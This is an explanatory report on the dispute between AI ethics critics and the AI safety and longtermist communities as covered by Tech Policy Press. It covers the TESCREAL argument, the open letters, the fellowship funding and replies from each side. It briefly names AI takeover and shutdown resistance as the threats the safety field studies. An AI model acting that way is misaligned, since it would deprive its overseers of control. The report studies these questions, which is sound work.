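# Tech Policy Press and the AI ethics critique of longtermist AI safety, 2023–2025

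## What is Tech Policy Press, and why did this dispute reach it?

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Between 2023 and 2025 it ran essays and podcast interviews in which critics argued that effective altruism, longtermism and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary) had too much influence on AI policy. Most of these critics worked in or near AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy that focuses on harms AI already causes. Their dispute was with people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI under control and prevent catastrophes from it. The dispute began before Tech Policy Press became involved, and much of it took place elsewhere.

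### The outlet and its funders

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press, and most of its early funding came from them and from small individual donations. According to Digital Content Next's conference biography *Justin Hendrix*, the outlet started in 2020 and published more than 300 pieces by 100 authors in its first year. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. The outlet is legally a charity, incorporated in Texas as Protego Press, the name of an earlier version of the project.

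Tech Policy Press says it aims to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". It lists its areas of concern as concentrated power, markets and labour, privacy and surveillance, geopolitics, racism and violence, and elections. Most of these are also standard subjects of AI ethics. Catastrophe from future AI is not on the list, though nothing in the list excludes it.

Outsiders write much of what Tech Policy Press publishes. Its masthead lists seven names, but it has more than 2,000 contributors, according to its profile at CPDP, a data protection conference (*Ramsha Jahangir*). In the outlet's early days, Hendrix (2021) promised in *The Aspen Tech Policy Hub Announces Partnership with Tech Policy Press* that trainees of the Aspen Institute's technology programme would contribute new articles and opinion pieces every month. The outlet also does its own reporting, hosts fellows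 and produces a podcast, which has passed 440 episodes. Recent episodes cover European data centres, US immigration enforcement and a clean-air lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI.

Under the outlet's rules, opinions belong to their authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the publication, its board or its staff. Many publications have a similar rule, but their editors still choose what to run.

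Tech Policy Press names its funders by year, without amounts:

| Year | Disclosed support |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on encrypted messaging apps); Knight Foundation; a fellowship for Hendrix at the Emerson Collective |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Silicon Valley Community Foundation; a donation from DuckDuckGo |
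| 2025 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Omidyar Network; a donation from DuckDuckGo |

Most of these are philanthropies with an interest in journalism, democracy or civil rights. DuckDuckGo is a search company that markets itself on privacy. None of the listed grants comes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some of the critics attacked its spending on AI safety. Community foundations distribute money on behalf of many donors, so the entry for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may not identify the original donor.

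The outlet says it makes editorial decisions independently of donors and occasionally publishes people whose organisations share a funder with it. It discloses no tie to the best-known funder of AI safety, and there is no evidence that Ford or MacArthur money bought criticism of that field. The funder list is compatible with editors publishing what they find interesting.

### Ethics, safety and the long run

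Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for over a decade, separates the two fields by emphasis in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He writes that AI ethics deals with bias, deepfakes and their threat to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy use of today's systems. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control, and with how to stop a system with the wrong goals from taking over or killing everyone. The fields overlap, most visibly in work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Häggström says he leans towards safety. A writer from AI ethics would probably put more weight on surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the power of the companies that build AI.

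Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism, a view many of its members hold, makes improving the long-run future a key moral priority. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The introduction to Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with a philosopher with objections to longtermism, similarly defines existential risks as threats that could "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future".

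Simple arithmetic connects the three ideas. Suppose a trillion people could live in the centuries ahead if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation, a billion lives. Few projects that help people alive today can match that figure, which is why longtermists rank existential risk so high. Their critics are alarmed by the same reasoning because almost any present injustice looks small beside a large enough imagined future. The result depends on the trillion figure, on the belief that anyone can measure or change such a small probability, and on counting future people equally with living ones.

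A person can worry about AI takeover without accepting longtermism. If the danger is close, it threatens people alive today, and concern for them is reason enough to worry. Häggström wants to retire the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because, by mid-2024, many people in and around the leading AI labs expected the critical breakthrough in less than ten years. AI safety and longtermism are therefore separate, even though they have shared people, money and arguments. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, two of the best-known critics, nonetheless treat longtermism and effective altruism as parts of a single bundle of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL.

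### Two letters and a summit

The bad feeling between the AI ethics and AI safety communities predates ChatGPT. In November 2022, a couple of weeks before the chatbot's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had only just joined the field of AI safety, gave a talk on it in Texas. Häggström recounts that Aaronson admitted to having once thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, before learning that the two communities "despise each other". The remark was a joke with some truth in it, and the dispute involved fairly few people at the time.

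In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By September the institute claimed more than 30,000 signatures in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

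Some people worried about AI's present harms objected to the reasoning behind a pause. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres blamed longtermists for the problem they were now warning about. Torres said they had "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", billionaires had believed them, and companies had started to build what they took for its precursors. A reader can accept this account of how the race began and still think a pause wise, because stopping a race may be a good idea whoever caused it.

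On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them, with more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. Meyer (2023) printed the full text the same day in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not request a moratorium or any other specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models.

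Complaints from the ethics side surged after the two letters, according to Häggström, who also looked for complaints from the safety side and found few. Safety researchers seldom objected to the work of AI ethicists, but they were annoyed at being told that talk of existential risk was harmful and ought to stop. Häggström has a side in the dispute, but had set out expecting to find it more symmetrical.

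Governments joined in that autumn, when the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main product was the Bletchley Declaration. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the declaration as a statement of intent with five main principles, beginning with human-centred, trustworthy and responsible AI. A critic at the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) answered that AI systems had already denied people state benefits, produced hate speech and mistranslated refugees' testimony, which led to their being refused asylum. The critic argued that the summit's idea of safety ignored these harms and focused on dangers "hundreds of years from now". The complaint about scope has some merit, although the declaration's first principle is broad enough to cover such cases. The time scale is wrong, because people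 who feared advanced AI in 2023 were mostly thinking of years or decades.

In August 2024, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was holding AI governance back. They urged both groups to push for the policies they agreed on.

### The critics' case reaches the outlet

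Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Tech Policy Press published *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), by Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Many advocates applauded, but Chen thought they should be warier.

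Chen takes from other researchers the idea that "AI safety" refers to a community more than a concept. On this view, the community is well funded and well connected, and includes both true believers in effective altruism and people with a business stake in AI. When politicians group that community with advocates for civil rights and workers, they create a coalition, and Chen worries about what it can then ask for.

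The main evidence is an analogy from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless white violence. Murakawa argues that this made the state's own lawful violence more legitimate. Reform came to mean modernising police bureaucracies, and prisons grew. Chen expects that AI systems will similarly face audits, evaluations and reporting requirements, while nobody any longer challenges their basic business of extracting data and labour.

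Chen's argument is a serious warning about how institutions absorb protest, and it could hold even if existential risk is real. Chen agrees that AI should be safe. But one historical parallel cannot show that testing rules for AI will crowd out stronger measures. Chen also describes a partial counterexample, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed harms in housing, work and education alongside rules for the most advanced models.

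Other contributions followed, including an essay on AGI by Eryk Salvaggio and podcast interviews in 2024 and 2025, one of them Navaroli's (2025) interview with Gebru in *Through to Thriving*. Others also took up the theme. In Germany, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said they took long-term risks seriously but found the analysis weak in much of the talk about superintelligence.

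### Writers sympathetic to AI safety

Tech Policy Press also published the AI safety side of the dispute, most clearly in a 14 November 2024 article by Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group. The group's priorities are plain from its *Hill Op-Ed* (2025), which faults a 273-page congressional report on AI for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, wants Congress to require safety tests before companies release their most powerful models. Opponents said such rules would hand the lead to China. Wilson replies that a good set of tests would cost about $235,000, which is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million spent training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million spent training GPT-4. The comparison leaves out the losses from delaying a release and from fixing or shelving a model that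 fails, which are probably what companies mind most. Even so, the tests would have to cost many times Wilson's estimate before the price alone became a serious objection.

Wilson also addresses the dispute itself, distinguishing "upstream" risks, which come from releasing a powerful model at all, from "downstream" risks, which come from particular uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Wilson thinks bias in hiring deserves attention but may be better handled later in the process. An AI ethicist could fairly object that present harms are always postponed in this way.

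Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is harder to assign to a camp. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Kasirzadeh accepts that AI could cause catastrophes and asks whether AI companies can measure the danger. The test case is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised stricter precautions as its models became more capable. Anthropic defined a catastrophe in that policy as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused by an AI model".

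Kasirzadeh finds the word "directly" too narrow because several models, each safe alone, might do great harm in combination. AI might also contribute to a disaster through a long chain of causes, for example by intensifying an arms race or by spreading misinformation until trust in democratic institutions breaks down. The policy's numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, cannot cover every possible misuse. Kasirzadeh would set the thresholds for the higher danger levels much more conservatively and bring company policies under regulation. In the acknowledgements, Kasirzadeh thanks fellows of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the safety community, but the worry about democratic institutions is typical of AI ethicists.

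The outlet's own reporting also included the views of safety researchers. In September 2024 Jesús Alvarado, then a fellow there, covered SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of advanced models test them for dangerous capabilities. *A Look at California’s Sweeping AI Safety Bill* (Alvarado, 2024) quotes Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who blamed the bill on an "illusion of 'existential risks'". It also cites Michael Cohen, an AGI safety researcher at Berkeley, who called some of the threats realistic and gave the example of a cyberattack that holds hospitals to ransom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

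Three articles show that the editors were willing to publish such work, but only a count of the whole archive would show what share of the output it made up. A tax filing for Protego Press, reproduced by Intellispect, reports more than 500 articles and podcasts in 2023 alone, so even ten essays against longtermism in a year would make up only about 2% of the total. "Platform for critiques" is accurate if it means that some contributors used the outlet to make this case. The evidence does not establish that this was an editorial line, although an outlet with this mission will naturally attract more writers from AI ethics than from AI safety.

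Tech Policy Press has continued to publish the critique. In a May article, *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, Maréchal (2026) wrote that effective altruists "flood the tech policy domain with cash" and described the 2026 US primaries as partly a proxy war between two TESCREAL camps. The outlet labeled the piece "Perspective", marking it as one contributor's opinion.

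## Do AI safety's ideas form one ideology, as the TESCREAL argument says?

The term "TESCREAL" groups people who want to halt the most advanced AI with people who want to build it as fast as they can. Maréchal describes them as two warring "TESCREAL camps." The term's inventors think the grouping is fair because both camps want much the same future.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres devised the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Torres had spent ten years in the movement it describes, and much of Torres's work there was on AI safety. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) explained that without the acronym, any account of the race to build AGI had to keep repeating seven long words. By then the *Financial Times* and Business Insider had used or investigated the term, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen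 had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

The online journal First Monday published the finished paper in April 2024, in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both have ties to Data & Society, the institute where Brian Chen directs policy. In *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), they argue that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. They gathered papers that had struggled to get published, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. That is a weaker check than review by strangers, although computer scientists who review a paper about their own field's ideology are not neutral either.

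### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They settle on seven:

- Transhumanism: people should develop and use technologies that enhance them, for example by giving them far longer lives or new senses.
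- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective altruism and longtermism.

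These definitions mostly follow Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Five of the seven are beliefs. The other two, rationalism and effective altruism, are communities, and people can join a community without accepting everything its other members believe.

Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist whose followers tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. They call this first-wave eugenics. In the 1990s genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation, and they call the thinking that welcomed it a second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Globaia, an online guide to the paper, dates the movement to the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres connect the other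 six ideologies to transhumanism and so trace all seven back to eugenics.

They also argue that the old prejudices persist. Their evidence includes offensive statements by key figures, support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence critics regard as scientific racism, and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. Such examples can show that some prominent people held these attitudes, but a survey would be needed to find out how common they are among thousands of others.

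The TESCREAL movements share members and rich backers. Jaiswal lists Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Andreessen among the current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into them. But Moskovitz funds AI safety research, and Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down causes deaths, so a total that includes both men's money is little help in working out what the money was for.

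Gebru and Torres's main conclusion is that the utopian and doomsday visions of AGI are "two sides of the same coin". In the literature they study, an AGI with the right values would solve humanity's problems, and one with the wrong values would by default destroy us. In both visions, AGI is the event that decides everything, and prominent people who warn of doom still think the potential benefits are worth the risk. Gebru and Torres argue that this fear also helps companies, because a firm that treats AGI as a safety problem can present itself as humanity's guardian while it releases unsafe products and accumulates power. They accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, but say the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

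### The May 2024 podcast

*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) brought the argument to Tech Policy Press three weeks after the paper appeared. The guests were Burrell, Metcalf, Torres and Shazeda Ahmed, co-author of a study of the AI safety community. All four had written for the special issue, and nobody from AI safety took part. Hendrix mostly asked the guests to explain their papers, and at the end thanked "four legacy humans", jokingly using a transhumanist term for people who stay as they are.

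Torres argued that profit explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft invested to make money. But in Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg helped found DeepMind because they already believed superintelligence would be the most important event in human history. Altman has said that Yudkowsky inspired him and many others to work on AGI. Without these ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

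The TESCREAL argument is strongest on the founders, because there it concerns what particular people read and said. Its claim that companies would not have pursued human-level AI without transhumanists is weaker. The researchers who named the field of AI in the 1950s already hoped to build machines with human-level intelligence, and the market for automated work would probably have led companies to try anyway.

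Torres also warned listeners about the word "extinction". Some of these philosophers count our descendants, even posthuman ones, as part of humanity, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call human extinction. Metcalf went further and said that for TESCREALists "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". Policymakers should know about this unusual definition, but it is a poor guide to texts like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, because most signatories presumably had the ordinary meaning in mind.

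Burrell and Metcalf declined to offer a rival utopia. Burrell wanted to return to traditional engineering, where a tool for diagnosing disease does only that. Metcalf wanted the government to fund research on technology's actual effects on people, and complained that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

### Becker and the billionaires

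A year later the podcast covered similar ground without the acronym. Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, interviewed Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, about the book *More Everything Forever*. Becker says technology billionaires have found an almost religious faith that convinces them their own interests coincide with humanity's. It promises a superintelligent AI and an interstellar paradise, and absolves them of legal and ethical limits in pursuing them. Becker traces this faith to eugenics, Christian millenarianism and bad readings of science fiction, origins close to those Gebru and Torres give.

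The best example in the interview is climate change. Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would solve the problem. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has argued that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should use even more energy to reach AGI sooner. Becker answers that the obstacle is mainly political persuasion, so a superintelligence could solve climate change only by taking over the world.

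Effective altruists come up once in the interview, when Hendrix, summarising the book, describes eugenics, racism and sexism as "rife in the subcommunities of rationalists and effective altruists". Hendrix then asks when Becker handed in the manuscript, and Becker answers before moving on to Vice President JD Vance and the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin. The interview contains no evidence for the charge, though the book may well. Altman, Schmidt and Musk want more AI, and a good part of the AI safety field exists to restrain people like them. Becker also says these ideas are much less popular among technology workers than among chief executives.

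Becker is certain that AGI, in the sense the billionaires mean, is not coming. That is a forecast about technology, and studying billionaires' beliefs can't test it.

### Common origins and common beliefs

The main published replies are to Torres, alone or with Gebru, not to Tech Policy Press. Brennan's essay mentions both authors but deals mostly with Torres's magazine articles. Two replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, date from 2021, before the acronym existed, so they address earlier versions of the argument.

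Brennan thinks the term "TESCREAL" has some use. People who argue about AI in Silicon Valley often take for granted that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Outsiders miss these assumptions because nobody states them. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. For example, an effective altruist can accept the arguments that AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman.

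Balwit (2021), in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, makes a similar point against two essays that Torres wrote for *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*. Balwit denies that transhumanism, space settlement or utilitarianism is an inherent part of longtermism, and describes transhumanism as a fringe view among longtermists. In Balwit's reading, even longtermists who like the idea of radical change mainly want to avoid closing off the choice forever. Metcalf's version differs in treating the survival of ordinary humans as itself the catastrophe.

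On the podcast, Ahmed unintentionally supplied some evidence for Brennan's side. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Ahmed also gave the best defence of having an acronym at all, which is that a name helps when people hide a connection. Ahmed and colleagues had seen forum posts in which people advised each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

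The strength of the claim depends on the noun used to describe TESCREAL. *Views on AI aren't binary*, in its account of the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers, describes TESCREAL as a name for "distinct but overlapping communities", which few people would dispute. "Bundle", the word in the 2024 paper's title, is a little stronger. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres writes of "TESCREALism" and of a single movement that dates from the early 1990s. Kessler, in a journal article on the ideas behind Big Tech, uses only longtermism, describing it as a mixture of Nick Bostrom's philosophy, effective altruism and Silicon Valley talk. That position is easier to defend because it does not require showing that seven ideologies are one.

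### Quotations in dispute

The older argument centres on Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risk. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield (2021) answers a short book by Torres. He concedes that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that newer versions of longtermism, above all Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, do not have the same problems.

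Balwit concedes less and accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom as ranking the reduction of existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replies that the target was the view Bostrom sets out, whatever Bostrom personally believes, and that the case for longtermism relies heavily on utilitarianism anyway. Both points may be true, but Balwit is right about this quotation, because a reader of the shortened version could not have known that the claim was conditional.

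Torres's use of another passage is harder to judge. Bostrom called a catastrophe from which civilisation might recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted this but left out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answers that the softer sentence has almost no influence on Bostrom's philosophy, while the concept of existential risk shapes much of it. That is a reasonable reading of Bostrom's work as a whole, but Torres could have quoted the sentence and then made this argument.

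The worst part of the dispute concerns the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country because of the effects on later generations. Torres linked the passage to white supremacy. Balwit points out that Beckstead wrote "all else being equal", that donations go further in poor countries, and that Beckstead was giving money to fight global poverty while still a student. Torres replies that Beckstead's generosity is irrelevant to a criticism of his idea. The passage does follow from weighing lives by their distant effects, so Torres has the better case for treating it as more than a stray remark, though Beckstead was comparing the consequences of saving people rather than their worth.

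The quotations reflect a real philosophical disagreement. Torres imagines Joey, who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, and Suzy, whose invention will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only total happiness counts, and the lost happiness is equal, Joey and Suzy have done equal harm. Torres finds this absurd, because Suzy has no victims. Many people will agree, and it is a serious objection to the kind of longtermism that counts the lost happiness of people who are never born. It does not apply to people who fear AI because it might harm those already alive.

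### The same future, opposite policies

Yudkowsky and Andreessen both belong to the TESCREAL bundle as Gebru and Torres define it. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen believes that delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. The similarity is real, but it wouldn't tell the peasant how either party would vote.

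Torres argues that the quarrel is superficial. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". On the podcast, Torres added that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as possible and only think that we are not ready for it. But over the next few years, forbidding AGI until we are ready has the same effect as forbidding it forever. Torres, by Brennan's account, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So on the most important policy question, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

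Later academic papers disagree on this. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats longtermism as a view that can lead either to criticism of AI on grounds of existential risk or to the belief that humanity's future requires AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents Andreessen's case for acceleration as a longtermist obligation. The passage it quotes does not fit that description well, because it is about present-day deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which people can want to reduce without any theory about the far future.

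Shared beliefs have some influence on what people do. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the TESCREAL bundle to develop AGI first. But the belief that AGI will decide everything can motivate opposite actions, depending on whom a person trusts with it. Someone who trusts their own judgement more than their rivals' has a motive to start a company, while someone who trusts nobody has a motive to shut the companies down.

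Torres also worries that people who expect paradise will excuse almost anything to reach it. Brennan replies that effective altruists talk openly about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, and that the careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs. Brennan also notes that the movement universally condemned the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known donors. That condemnation came after the fraud, so it doesn't show whether the movement's ideas helped cause it.

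Brennan argues that the disagreement over priorities is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and longtermists spend more effort on AI because they think it more dangerous. Brennan goes too far in adding that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", since how much a one-in-a-thousand risk matters depends partly on how much weight one gives future people. Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's calls to halt technological innovation and economic growth. Torres ought to answer this criticism, but the TESCREAL argument could be sound even if Torres had no workable plan for society.

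### Eugenics and the truth about risk

Brennan does not address the claim about eugenics. Balwit did in 2021, and replied that modern medicine has a dark past too. Some doctors experimented on prisoners of war, but people do not conclude that everyone who supports medical trials is morally suspect. Similarly, Galton gave statistics the ideas of regression and correlation, and researchers use both to document racial discrimination. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the entire history of these ideas, whether a powerful AI system would resist being switched off depends on how people build and train it.

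An idea's bad origin can still be a reason to examine it more closely. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that some people had more of, and some arguments about superintelligence may rely on a similar picture. If that picture is wrong, those arguments need revising. The origin may also help explain whose views get heard. *Whose Safety?* charges that the humanity the TESCREAL bundle promises to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people. Evidence about the field's research and policies could support or weaken that charge. How dangerous AI is remains a separate question, because an AI that killed everyone would kill marginalised people too.

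According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some in AI ethics also think elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI disaster likely to affect them. That may be so, but a threat can be real even if people have self-interested reasons for noticing it.

On the podcast, Ahmed came closest to arguing about risk itself. Ahmed said that instructions for making bioweapons have been on the internet for decades, and that a would-be attacker would still have to physically make one. This is the right kind of objection, but it covers only one threat, and it would fail if AI could help with the practical steps that written instructions leave out.

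The paper's best argument about danger does not depend on its history of these ideas. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Testers can look for particular dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. They cannot list every use of a machine that is supposed to do everything, so a system could pass every test and still have many untested uses. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-defined systems instead. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody should be building AGI now, though for different reasons.

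## Did Open Philanthropy's money steer AI policy in Washington?

The TESCREAL argument is about beliefs, but the critics also complained about money. Much of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Grant records can help check Jacob Metcalf's figure of $10 million a year for congressional fellowships.

Tech Policy Press published little about this. It ran Metcalf's remark and a few opinion pieces on the AI safety community's influence, but apparently no investigation of the fellows, the RAND Corporation or similar think tanks. Most of the facts come from Brendan Bordelon's coverage for Politico in late 2023 and from reporting by Semafor and the Washington Examiner.

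### How the fellowships worked

Bordelon explained in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. A senator's office that cannot afford an AI specialist can therefore accept one whose salary a nonprofit pays.

Open Philanthropy (2022) lists a grant of $2,869,940 for its first class of 15 fellows, who were to work on AI or biosecurity. That comes to about $190,000 each, including training costs and payments to some hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, among them Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Three went to federal departments and agencies. Only two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

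Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, ran that first round and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described its placement process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how the policy world works, then talk to offices and think tanks that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years, and the fellow and the host decide what the work will be. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. A newer Horizon recruitment notice offers $78,000 to more than $190,000.

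The programme has grown quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has made more than 80 placements since 2022 and promises another 35 in 2026, according to its early-2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others have worked at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

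Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $14 million came through two intermediaries, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the original donors of nearly half the money are unknown. Metcalf's figure of $10 million a year is close to Horizon's average annual grant income. Unless Metcalf was also counting other programmes, it looks too high for Congress alone, since most fellows seem to have gone elsewhere.

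### What Politico found

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Bordelon found a Horizon fellow in each of their offices, although Young's worked on biosecurity and, a spokesperson said, had little to do with AI policy. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. At least two fellows attended the Senate's closed AI forum that September, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

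The fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. Bordelon's report gives these larger grants:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million |
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
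| April 2023 | RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million |

CSET alone received more than 30 times the cost of the first class of fellows. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending to address harms from future AI at more than $330 million. Matsakis also described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, that wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. But not all their money came from Moskovitz. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for everything himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with anonymous donors from technology and finance.

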